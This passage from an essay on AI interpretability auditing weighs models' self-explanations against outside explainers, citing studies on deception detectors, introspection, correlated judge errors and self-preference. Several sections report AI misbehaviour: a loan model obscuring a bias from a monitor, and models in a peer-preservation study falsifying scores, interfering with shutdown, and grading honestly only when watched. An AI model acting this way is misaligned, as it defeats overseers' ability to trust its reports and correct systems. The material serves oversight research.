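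### The activations still come from the subject

An outside explainer still reads activations that the subject produced, just as an outside accountant works from the client's books. Choosing a different explainer does not make those activations neutral. If the subject represents a goal in an unusual form, a probe could measure the activations perfectly and still miss the goal. Ghanem and Al-Bander ask whether the audited party could have altered the evidence, and by that standard no explainer that depends on activations is fully independent.

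Evading an outside tool is probably harder than misleading a reader. A model can mislead a reader with one false sentence, but to evade a tool it would have to keep using the information while representing it in a form the tool doesn't detect, usually without knowing which tool the auditor will choose. Evasion becomes easier if developers train the model against the tool's output, since this rewards any change that stops the warnings, including one that leaves the goal in place.

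### Too few known cases

Testing a tool also requires cases whose right answer is known. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't have such cases for strategic deception, the kind that matters most for safety. They define it as a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. To label an example, someone has to know the model's beliefs and goals, which often can't be determined from the text alone.

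In one example, a model learned to assess loan applications. Its training favoured some nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, so the model described the other applicants more critically. This could be a plan to fool the monitor or a reflex. A model may also treat an invented scenario as role-play, or a prompt may change what the model believes, in which case its statement is sincere. Smith and colleagues illustrate the role-play problem with an example from MASK, the benchmark on which the standard deception probe had its worst result. The example and that result come from different parts of MASK, but some of the probe's apparent errors could still be due to doubtful labels.

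Model organisms help less than researchers had hoped. Fine-tuning changes what a model does but doesn't guarantee that it has the intended belief or motive. Models trained to lie often confess as soon as someone asks, which suggests that the lying wasn't very strategic. If researchers train them not to confess, it becomes harder to check whether the training worked. The model in the auditing game partly avoids this problem, because its builders could confirm the objective from behaviours they had never rewarded. It is less clear that the model's secrecy is strategic, since it came from direct penalties and could be a reflex.

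An autoencoder with enough dictionary entries will also match some known concepts by chance. In the study with the bird pictures, an untrained autoencoder scored better at matching them as its dictionary grew from 128 entries to 4,096. A score therefore means little without an untrained autoencoder for comparison.

All this is reason to have less confidence in an outside tool's error rate, but not to favour the model's own account. As Smith and colleagues point out, many of the same problems apply to asking a model whether it just lied.

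### Why Nanda expects no reliable test for deception

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote that paper, leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He used to think interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. The reasoning, which resembles the case for outside explainers, is that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder. Nanda now thinks this is a double standard, because people who reason this way take the weaknesses of behavioural tests seriously but assume interpretability has none as deep.

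Nanda thinks the tools miss things, and that without a ground truth nobody can say how much. Models seem to contain a long tail of messy special cases alongside their tidier structure, and a capable model might learn to make its computations opaque to a particular tool. The hardest problem is proving a negative. Researchers can point to signs of deception if they find them, but to rule deception out they would have to know that nothing relevant lies in the part of the model that the tools leave unexplained. Nanda isn't very confident in this forecast, partly because large numbers of AI researchers might find methods nobody has thought of.

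He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. The worked example shows roughly how demanding that is. If 90% of sound models still get clean reports, the tool could miss only about 0.8% of misaligned models for a clean report to lower the chance of misalignment from 10% to 0.1%. To establish that miss rate with 95% confidence, an auditor would have to test the tool on about 370 separate misaligned models without a single miss, and the auditing game provided one.

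Nanda compares interpretability with behavioural tests, and this comparison gives no reason to prefer a model's own account. He still wants interpretability as one of several layers of defence, because a tool with some signal helps if its errors differ from those of the other layers, even if it is no more accurate. This standard is much lower than reliability, and the outside explainer in the worked example could meet it even though it misses three in ten misaligned models.

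He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it isn't. A warning, like an admission, gives the auditor something to check. In the auditing game, Team 1's feature led to documents that anyone on the team could read, so nobody had to trust the feature for long.

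## The case for the model's own account: better access to its own workings

An outside explainer may be free of the subject's goals but have much less information than the subject does. Belinda Li, the MIT researcher who led the work on training Llama to describe its own features, builds on this point in her proposal for "introspective interpretability." Her argument starts with ChatGPT, whose main technology was years old when a simple chat window brought it to the public. Interpretability tools have also become more powerful, but ordinary users can't run them, and the tools answer a limited set of questions about models far smaller than those in everyday use. Li proposes making the model itself the interface to its internals. For example, a user who asked why the model had diagnosed acid reflux would learn that their own suggestion had swayed it.

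Li counts a model as introspective if it meets three conditions. First, its descriptions of itself must be accurate. Second, the descriptions and what they describe must change together. If further training makes the model less willing to go along with users, its descriptions should change to match, and if it is trained to say that it ignores users' suggestions, it should start ignoring them. Third, the model must have privileged access to itself. Anything it could learn only by trying prompts on itself doesn't count, because a rival explainer may also run the model on test prompts.

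Under this definition, introspective methods always outperform outside explainers, because a method that did no better wouldn't count as introspective. Which kinds of explanation have such a method is still an open question, though Li expects that many do.

### Why a model might explain itself better

One reason to use a model's own account is that the model can draw on all of its computation, while an outside explainer receives only what researchers pass to it, often just some of the model's activations. Li thinks this extra access could reveal failures that an outsider with the same resources would struggle to detect.

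Another argument for using the model's own account is efficiency. The model can already use its own activations, since it does so whenever it produces text. A different model first has to learn how those activations correspond to its own, which requires training examples that are expensive to make.

Li also argues that self-explanation would be available to people who will never use an interpretability tool. They could ask follow-up questions, choose how much detail they want and correct misunderstandings in the same conversation. A separate tool might contradict the chatbot, which Li worries would confuse users and undermine their trust in the chatbot. For an auditor, however, such a contradiction is a good reason to investigate, and an auditor who relies only on the model's account will never find one.

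Li would also like training to work in the other direction, changing a model's behaviour until it matches the explanation. A user could tell the model to stop taking gender into account, and its internal procedure would change accordingly. This might narrow the gap between what a model does and what it reports, but only for behaviour that somebody checks against the report.

She does not expect introspection to replace other methods. Tools that work directly on a model's mechanisms would still supply the training labels and the tests, and she doubts that self-explanation will ever give a complete account of a model.

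### One subject, several explainers

The main evidence for privileged access comes from an experiment by Li and colleagues. They trained several models on the same labels for the features of Llama-3.1-8B, then tested each model on features it had not seen and on full activations. A full activation usually mixes many features, so it has no reference label to check an explanation against.

The researchers therefore treated each full activation as a direction and scored its description with the same kind of prediction test used for feature labels. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured strengths, multiplied by 100. In the table below, similarity is the correlation, on the same text, between the explainer's and the subject's activations along the subject's features.

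| Explainer | Similarity to the subject | Agreement with labels, unseen features | Score on full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the subject | 100% | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 94% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 89% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after alignment | 54% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without alignment | Not reported | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |
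| Lookup of the most similar labelled feature | Not applicable | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 100% | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Qwen scored only six points below the subject on unseen features, but less than half as much as the subject on full activations, which are unlike anything in the training data. The subject's advantage is therefore largest on unfamiliar material. This matters for audits because a hidden goal probably won't resemble an explainer's training examples either. Even without training, the subject outscored the trained versions of Qwen and the 70B model on full activations, although its score of 43.3 comes from picking the best of five attempts.

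The 70B model is nearly nine times the size of the subject and comes from the same developer, yet without alignment it had the lowest score. Its activations have twice as many dimensions as the subject's, so the researchers added a linear map to convert between them. The model scored 12.6 when the map started from random numbers and was learned along with the task. It scored 33.8 when the researchers first fitted the map to line up the two models' activations on the same text. Much of the model's low score therefore came from the mismatch between the two sets of activations. The same may be true of Qwen. Its near-zero similarity shows that its coordinates don't line up with the subject's, but doesn't show that it represents different things.

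Self-explanation also needed far fewer labels. With 1,024 training features per layer, 0.8% of the total, the subject model scored about 44 on full activations, which was 89% of its final score. Qwen scored about 10, which was 46% of its much lower final score.

Li and colleagues also ran two tests in which Qwen and Llama each explained both itself and the other model. In the first, the explainer predicted how the subject's output would change if researchers replaced an activation with one from a different text. In the second, it predicted how the subject's answer to a multiple-choice question would change if researchers removed a hint such as "The answer is B". The table shows how often the whole prediction was right.

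| Prediction | Subject | The subject's own predictions | The other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing an activation | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Effect of replacing an activation | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Effect of removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Effect of removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 56.7% |

Each model did better than the other at explaining itself, so the result can't be due to one of them being a better explainer in general. But reading activations may contribute little to this advantage. Without the replacement activation, Qwen still predicted its own output correctly 59.9% of the time, better than Llama did with the activation. Qwen could probably work out much of the answer from the question's text, by computing what it would say.

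The hint test also gives some support to Li's hope that training can make models more forthcoming. Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had built the test so that it would do so in about half. Training largely corrected this. The researchers could get correct answers to train on by removing the hint and seeing what happened, but no such answers are available for a goal that nobody has found.

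A trained model can correct errors in the labels that outside methods supplied for its training. One feature was active on phrases like "rather than" and "not". Its reference label described technical terms related to computation, but the trained explainer called it "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts". A person reviewed 100 descriptions that had received the lowest possible agreement score and attributed about 44 to poor reference labels and about 27 to clear mistakes by the explainer.

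### An advantage that siblings share

The first table supports the claim that the subject has privileged access compared with Qwen, but hardly compared with its sibling Llama-3-8B. The subject's lead over Llama-3-8B on full activations is 0.4 points, less than the standard error of either score. When the subject was Google's Gemma-2-9B, its instruction-tuned version described its features much better than it did, scoring 57 to its 43. Llama scored 34. Li and colleagues conclude that models give better explanations when their activations are similar to the subject's, and that the instruction-tuned Gemma's extra abilities outweighed its small differences from the subject.

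If the advantage depends on similarity to the subject, an auditor could get most of it from a sibling model without asking the subject. This would rule out direct self-review but introduce the familiarity threat, since the models that read the subject's activations most easily are also the most likely to share its faults. An auditor who wants more distance has to accept a worse reading or put effort into translation, as the researchers did with the 70B model. The auditor could also use the lookup, which has no goals and scored 38.9 on full activations, better than Qwen or either version of the 70B model, but it can only repeat existing labels.

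Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the self-advantage follows from the architecture. A model computes in its own coordinates, so its activations reach it in a form it can already use, while any other model must learn to convert them. They accept that the advantage exists but don't consider it evidence of introspection in the psychological sense, which they think requires an internal state that represents another internal state. Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is unusually large, which could detect tampering reliably without representing it.

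The researchers also examined the finding that models can sometimes detect a concept planted in their activations. In some trials, they left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported that their activations had been tampered with in these trials. When the researchers added a separate answer option for manipulation through the prompt, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two apart, so the models may have detected only that something was unusual.

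An auditor doesn't need to decide whether an accurate report counts as introspection, but the source of the accuracy matters. Working in the right coordinates makes a model better at reading its activations but doesn't affect whether it reports what it reads. The example of the rule also suggests that a report can be accurate throughout testing because it depends on a cue that usually accompanies the truth, then fail when the cue is absent.

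Some apparent self-knowledge doesn't depend on internal access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment on *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A model can write a sentence and then correctly estimate the temperature it was running at. But a model told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reports a high temperature whatever the real setting, and a different model that reads the same prompt and sentence estimates the temperature equally well. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites another case, a study of models' judgments about language in which the advantage of self-report came largely from how similar the models were.

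Singh and colleagues describe a study by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) as the most carefully controlled positive result so far. The study trained GPT-4o to choose products for 100 imaginary customers, each with randomly generated preferences, such as how much a customer cared about each of five attributes of a flat. The model saw examples of choices but never the preferences themselves. When later asked how heavily it weighed each attribute, it gave answers that correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices, and at 0.74 after training on examples of accurate reports. It could not have guessed random preferences from common sense, and it gave its reports in a fresh conversation, where it couldn't look back at its choices. An outsider could still estimate the weights by collecting enough of the model's choices, which is how the researchers measured them.

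### Do a model's explanations help to predict it?

Describing activations is very different from answering the questions Li's ordinary user would ask. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tests explanations of everyday decisions. In one example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will decide about a patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. If age determined the first answer, a good explanation would mention it, which should make the prediction more accurate.

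The researchers measured the share of the predictor's mistakes that the explanation removes. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the explanation has removed 9 of 30 points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%.

To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful in all five families, by about two to four percentage points. Some of this advantage could come from a model's access to the reasoning it writes before answering, but the Gemma models, which write none, also had an advantage.

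Models' own explanations have a consistent but small advantage over substitutes written by other models. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations gave a gain of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for the substitutes. In every family, the substitutes provided at least 88% of the benefit, although the models that wrote them had no access to the subject's internals and no training on its behaviour. A model with either might well write explanations that help as much as the subject's own.

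Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, gave the outsider that training. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and got the correct answers by running the edited prompts. For each model being predicted, both models trained on the same 23,944 examples and answered about 1,400 or 1,500 new questions. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. All four trained predictors came close to or matched Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that had no special training and had only read the conversation.

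This conflicts with the hint test, in which Li and colleagues found a clear self-advantage for the same pair of models. Karvonen and colleagues aren't sure why the results differ. They suggest that privileged access may be fragile, and mention an earlier hint test with GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B that found no self-advantage. Their own questions also covered a much wider range of behaviour, so both models may still have been learning what the subject generally does. An advantage might appear only with more data.

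The kind of question could matter too. To predict what it would answer without a hint, a model only has to answer the multiple-choice question. Karvonen and colleagues asked, for example, whether renaming the parameters in a piece of code would stop a model from misdescribing it. A model can't easily answer that by simulating its own response, because the response is long and varies between attempts. If this difference matters, privileged access may be strongest where a model can quickly simulate itself, and an auditor can also easily settle such questions by running the model.

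Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to give open-ended explanations, which are closer to what Li has in mind for users. These explanations helped weak models predict the subject, but their confident, specific claims were often wrong and misled strong models. A user with no other source of information would have trouble noticing the errors.

The evidence is more encouraging on whether explanations can follow a model's behaviour as it changes. Li lists this as an open problem, because the training labels describe the model as it was before the training. In *Introspective Coupling*, she and her colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on fixed labels while penalising large changes in its behaviour, but some changes happened anyway. Where the old and new behaviour differed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for questions with hints, 82% for moral judgments of people's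 stories and 63% for refusals. The labels alone could not have taught it this, because they described the old behaviour. Replacing the model's activations also tended to shift the behaviour and the explanation together, with a correlation of 0.89, which suggests that the two share much of their computation.

Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new, but with it they followed the model's actual behaviour, even when that was unflattering, such as giving in to a user's hint. This is the best reason to think training could make self-explanations more informative about flaws.

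Barez and colleagues conclude from the mixed record that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable.

### Why average accuracy does not remove the conflict

Even if a model were reliably much better than an outsider at explaining its own internals, the conflict of interest would remain, because an average doesn't show where the errors fall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model and an outsider label the same 1,000 features, and ten of these bear on a hidden goal. The model's average accuracy wouldn't show whether its errors fall on those ten.

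| Features labelled correctly | Subject | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| The 990 ordinary features | 950 | 792 |
| The 10 features that bear on the goal | 0 | 8 |
| All 1,000 | 950 | 800 |

The subject's labels are right 95% of the time and the outsider's 80%, so the subject's are better for a general map of the model. But an auditor looking for the goal will find nothing in the subject's labels and eight leads in the outsider's.

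Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem. Labelling all ten features correctly would have raised the subject's accuracy only from 95% to 96%, a difference about the size of the standard error in Li and colleagues' comparison on unseen features. Checking a random sample of 50 labels wouldn't help much either. About 60% of such samples would include none of the ten, and in the rest, a wrong label for a goal feature would look like one of the two or three ordinary mistakes the auditor expected.

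The example assumes the worst about the subject. If its errors fell at random, it would label nine or ten of the goal features correctly and be the better choice for this purpose too. The outsider is better only if the subject is wrong on more than 20% of the goal features, which is four times its average error rate. A mild bias would not raise the error rate that far, but deliberate concealment or a blind spot that covered the goal would.

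An auditor can also use both sets of labels and investigate where they differ. If the two explainers' mistakes on ordinary features are unrelated, their labels will differ on about 230 of the 1,000 features, including eight of the ten that matter. The subject's high accuracy helps by keeping the number of disagreements down. Its account therefore helps the auditor find the goal, even though it is wrong about every feature connected with that goal.

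None of these studies tested a model with a reason to mislead. Li and colleagues used ordinary versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and Karvonen and colleagues studied how ordinary models behaved in conversations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested commercial and open models with no known hidden goals. The paper identifies an important unanswered question: how faithfulness in harmless settings relates to faithfulness in settings where a model may try to obscure its reasoning. It also warns that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

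That study does include some cases where the truth might be embarrassing. Between 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. Explanations helped least with moral dilemmas like this one, where the average gain was 6%, compared with 43% for predicting diabetes.

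This could mean that models misreport motives that look bad, but other results count against it. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race or sex. The researchers think most of the failures occurred because it is difficult to put a decision into words. In any case, incentives this weak are a poor guide to what a model would do to protect a goal.

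Li and colleagues don't claim to have dealt with this problem. They warn that more accurate self-descriptions could lead people to rely on them too heavily or to trust a misaligned model too much. When the stakes are high, they want people to always check these descriptions against more rigorous methods. They add that a model that better understands its own workings and training might also become better at deception, for example by behaving differently in evaluations than in use.

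## The objection that an AI explainer shares the subject's errors and interests

An auditor who distrusts a model's account of itself will usually turn to another language model, because people can't label millions of features by hand. The objection is that this doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The second model was trained on much of the same text with similar methods, so it may make the same mistakes. It may also judge the work of models in its own family too leniently, or protect another AI from the consequences of a bad report.

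Each problem needs its own remedy. Choosing an explainer from another developer should reduce favouritism towards models of the same family, but it does little about mistakes that every developer's models make. It also may not stop the explainer from protecting the subject, since a model could protect an AI that it has no connection with.

### How often different models give the same wrong answer

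Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared stored answers to multiple-choice questions from 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. Looking only at errors matters because two good models agree most of the time simply by being right.

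Questions on Helm have three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average pair matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

Models from the same company matched more often, but so did more accurate models. On Helm, a shared company added about 2 percentage points to the match rate, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched 13.5 points more often than two average ones. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, a shared company added 7 points, a shared base architecture 8, and the same increase in accuracy 5. One pair on Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers know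 of no public link between them. An auditor therefore can't assume that models sold under different names have different origins.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Their measure of similarity builds on an older one that corrects for chance agreement. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The older measure scores that pair 0. It scores an equally accurate pair 0.5 if they match on 91% of questions, and 1 if they always match. The newer measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

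In one study, researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The models' errors became more similar as accuracy rose, and harder questions explained little of the increase. The researchers' preliminary analysis suggests that a different architecture may not be enough to make models err differently.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges that picked the better response in each of 400 pairs. The judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, that correlation means that when one is wrong, the other is wrong too about 60% of the time. They also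 tested three of Google's Gemini models. Across all six judges, pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among the Gemini models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI judges from seven model families on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label counted as correct. By the usual formula for partly correlated reports, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In each of the three most closely correlated pairs, the judges came from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.9, and so did asking all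 nine to reason step by step.

Replacing the explainer may not expose a wrong feature label if both models make the same error. If the replacement also classifies New York as a capital, the label "capital cities" will score 0.99 again, now with the apparent support of a second company's model. The replacement would then miss the repeated errors that Barez and colleagues warn of when a single model labels every feature.

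These studies measured knowledge and judgment, not explanations of activations, so they give only a rough idea of how often explainers would share an error. Wrong answer keys may also inflate the figures. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. On six of those questions, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was right.

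Such questions are rare, but they have a large effect when judges are very accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of a test's reference answers are wrong and that each judge makes mistakes on 4% of pairs, independently of the others. The judges' measured errors would still have a correlation of about 0.46. This could explain part of the 0.56 correlation among the newest judges. It is less likely to explain Kohli's result, because the judges' errors remained correlated on items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

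### Favouring a model's own family

A judge might also favour a related model's work because it knows who did it. Anthropic checks whether its models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it, and publishes the results in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that accompany new models. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the bias was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. A bias of 0.2 points would matter only for work close to a pass mark. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, showed measurable favouritism, and Sonnet 4.6 fell in between.

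Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 also includes a self-preference test. The result is important because other Claude models did much of the evaluating. The previous version, Opus 4.7, summarised the new model's training transcripts for review and scored how well the new model followed Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Mythos Preview and a variant of Opus 4.7 were the investigators in the automated audits. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, though the UK AI Security Institute and the testing company Andon Labs also examined the model.

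A low self-preference score is weak evidence that this arrangement is sound, because the test changes only what the judge is told about who wrote the transcript. If Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had both picked up the same bad habit in training, Opus 4.7 would probably overlook it whoever it thought the author was. Detecting this leniency would require comparing Opus 4.7's judgments with those of people or models from other families on the same transcripts.

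Goel and colleagues found this kind of leniency when they had nine judges decide, using only their own knowledge, whether 39 models had answered questions correctly. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. When the researchers scored multiple-choice versions of the questions against an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was right 51% of the time.

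A judge can overrate related models without favouring them, because it has no reason to reject a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues showed this by marking other models against one model's stored answers, which ruled out favouritism because the judge never saw the other models' work. Models less accurate than the judge still scored too high, especially those from the same company, while more accurate models scored too low. A weak explainer could likewise reject a correct description from a more accurate subject.

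An AI reviewer can still give useful criticism of a model it is related to. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the Opus 4.8 system card, and the model pointed out that none of the evaluations tested for gaming of the training process. A shared origin makes it harder for a reviewer to notice mistakes it would also make, but a missing test isn't necessarily one of these.

### Protecting another AI

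In these studies of judges, a bad verdict had no consequences for the model under review. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) added consequences. In one task, a model scored 20 outputs from another AI against a benchmark, and a score below a threshold would lead to the other AI's retirement. The researchers had designed the outputs to fail. They told the models about past dealings with the other AI but never asked them to protect it.

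All eight models tested in a study led by Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song sometimes tried to protect another AI model from shutdown, at rates of up to 99%. Some put errors into their reports, and others interfered with the shutdown itself. Song said in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the models worked out their relationship to the other model from documents they came across during the task. Fortune also reports that models sometimes graded accurately when they believed people were monitoring them and changed the scores when they didn't. An explainer could therefore do well in a supervised trial and still give misleading reports in use.

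*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication on five of the eight models, confirmed that the behaviour exists and that models protect an AI more when it has a record of cooperating with them, but it did not confirm how common the behaviour is. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but some of those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash.

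The replication also replaced the AI with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, protection of the employee didn't differ significantly from protection of the AI. This counts against loyalty among AI systems as the cause, though the replication didn't identify another cause. It also suggests that switching to an unrelated explainer may not help, if the protection depends on the harm to whoever is under review rather than on a family connection.

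It is unclear whether better models will do this less. Protection was generally less common in the larger models of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, but the decline wasn't steady. More reasoning before acting made it more common in Gemini 3 Flash and less common in GPT-5.2. Some Claude models refused the task instead, sometimes because they considered the shutdown unethical. An open refusal is a much smaller problem for an auditor than a false score, because the auditor knows the result is missing.

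Potter and colleagues tested models that judged another AI's work, not models that explained its internals. An explainer that labels features from 40 short excerpts usually has no information about which model is being studied or what will happen to it. Auditors could withhold this information, as some journals hide authors' names from reviewers. It would be harder to withhold from an AI agent that spends hours investigating a model and reads the project's files. Such an agent might protect the subject, which is one reason to accept Barez and colleagues' low rating of automated interpretability's robustness to deception.

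### How much independence is left

Another AI is a weaker check if it shares some of the subject's errors, but it can still catch others. In the earlier example with 1,000 features, ten were relevant to the hidden goal. The outsider labelled eight of those correctly, while the subject labelled none correctly. If the outsider repeated the subject's mistakes 60% of the time, as the newest judges seem to do with each other, it could still label four correctly.

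Independence also has to be weighed against accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of the leading judges and those of small open models, but the small models were right only about 66% of the time. The table uses their rounded averages to show what a second judge would add. In this example, the first judge is wrong on 80 of 1,000 pairs, and an auditor investigates every pair on which the second judge disagrees. The last row is hypothetical.

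| Second judge | Errors of the first judge that it exposes | Disagreements to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model, 92% accurate, correlation 0.56 | 32 of 80 | 65 |
| A small open model, 66% accurate, correlation 0.07 | 44 of 80 | 348 |
| A model that is 92% accurate, with unrelated errors | 74 of 80 | 147 |

The small model exposes more of the first judge's errors than the leading model does, but only one in eight of its disagreements reveals an error, compared with one in two for the leading model. An auditor with time for 65 investigations would find more errors with the leading model, even though it shares some of the first judge's errors. An auditor who must not miss a flaw might use both.

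Votes from mixed groups gave similar results. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the same 400 pairs, a majority vote of the mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok on their own. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed group did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

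An auditor may be able to find an explainer that is both capable and different from the subject. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a way to compare models using only their text. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then used a compression program to measure how much shorter two models' answers became when compressed together instead of separately. A large reduction means the answers share patterns. Texts can also compress well together because they use the same characters, so the researchers corrected for this with scrambled copies.

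Tieman and Markou then compared the models' wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks, using a scale on which 0 means no more agreement than chance. Pairs with the most similar patterns scored 0.167, and those with the least similar patterns scored 0.086. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference, with scores of 0.141 and 0.139 at its two extremes. Choosing a model with dissimilar patterns might therefore remove about half of the agreement beyond chance, though they haven't yet tested whether groups chosen this way perform better.

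A different kind of AI isn't necessarily independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language models with *decision models*, another type of judge, and reports that the two types' errors are correlated. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Shared training could explain this, but so could unstated marking conventions or disagreement among the people who supplied the correct scores.

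People appear to be more independent of each other than models are. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. The estimate for people is probably too high. Kohli drew each item's ten labels at random from the pool of human answers, which hides any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes across many items. Kohli also treated the most common human answer as the correct one, so a mistake made by the majority would have counted as correct.

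Simple tools avoid some shared errors. With a sparse autoencoder, a mistake such as taking New York for a capital can enter the explanation only when a language model labels the feature. An auditor could have people check the few labels that matter most and leave the rest to a model.

How much the shared errors matter also depends on the flaw. An explainer from another developer is most likely to miss common misconceptions and habits that standard training methods reward, such as flattering users. It is less likely to miss a goal that only the subject has, like the one researchers invented for Anthropic's auditing game. The benchmarks mostly measure mistakes that models pick up from common sources, so they probably overstate how often an unrelated explainer would miss such a goal. They would be a better guide if the usual training methods gave many models the same goal, such as getting a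 high score by any means.

A low average correlation among explainers wouldn't rule out a shared weakness. Hossain and colleagues found that when only some of the judges in a group share a weakness, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority's decisions become less reliable. An auditor who uses several explainers would therefore need to know whether they fail together on the flaw in question, and a general benchmark can't establish this.

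## The view that tests matter more than who gives the account

If every available explainer might share the subject model's errors or protect its interests, an auditor can test the claims instead of looking for an explainer to trust. Anyone can check by multiplying that 8,051 is 83 times 97, no matter who claims it or what they gain from it. On this view, an account of a model's internals should be believed to the extent that its predictions pass tests. Even an explainer with something to hide can supply useful hypotheses, because tests can expose the false ones.

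Barez and colleagues recommend a similar approach, which is to draw hypotheses from the model's account, test them with experiments on the model, and then use other tools to work out the mechanism. The approach works best on claims about why a model gave a particular answer, because an auditor can remove the supposed cause and run the model again.

### Removing a hint

In a typical check, the prompt contains a multiple-choice question and the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". The model chooses B and writes that the professor's opinion made no difference. If that is true, the model should choose B about as often without the sentence.

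The auditor deletes only the sentence and runs the model again. A single rerun isn't enough, because the model's answers vary and it may choose B anyway. In Eftekharizadeh's hint experiments, models picked the hinted option about 22% of the time when there was no hint.

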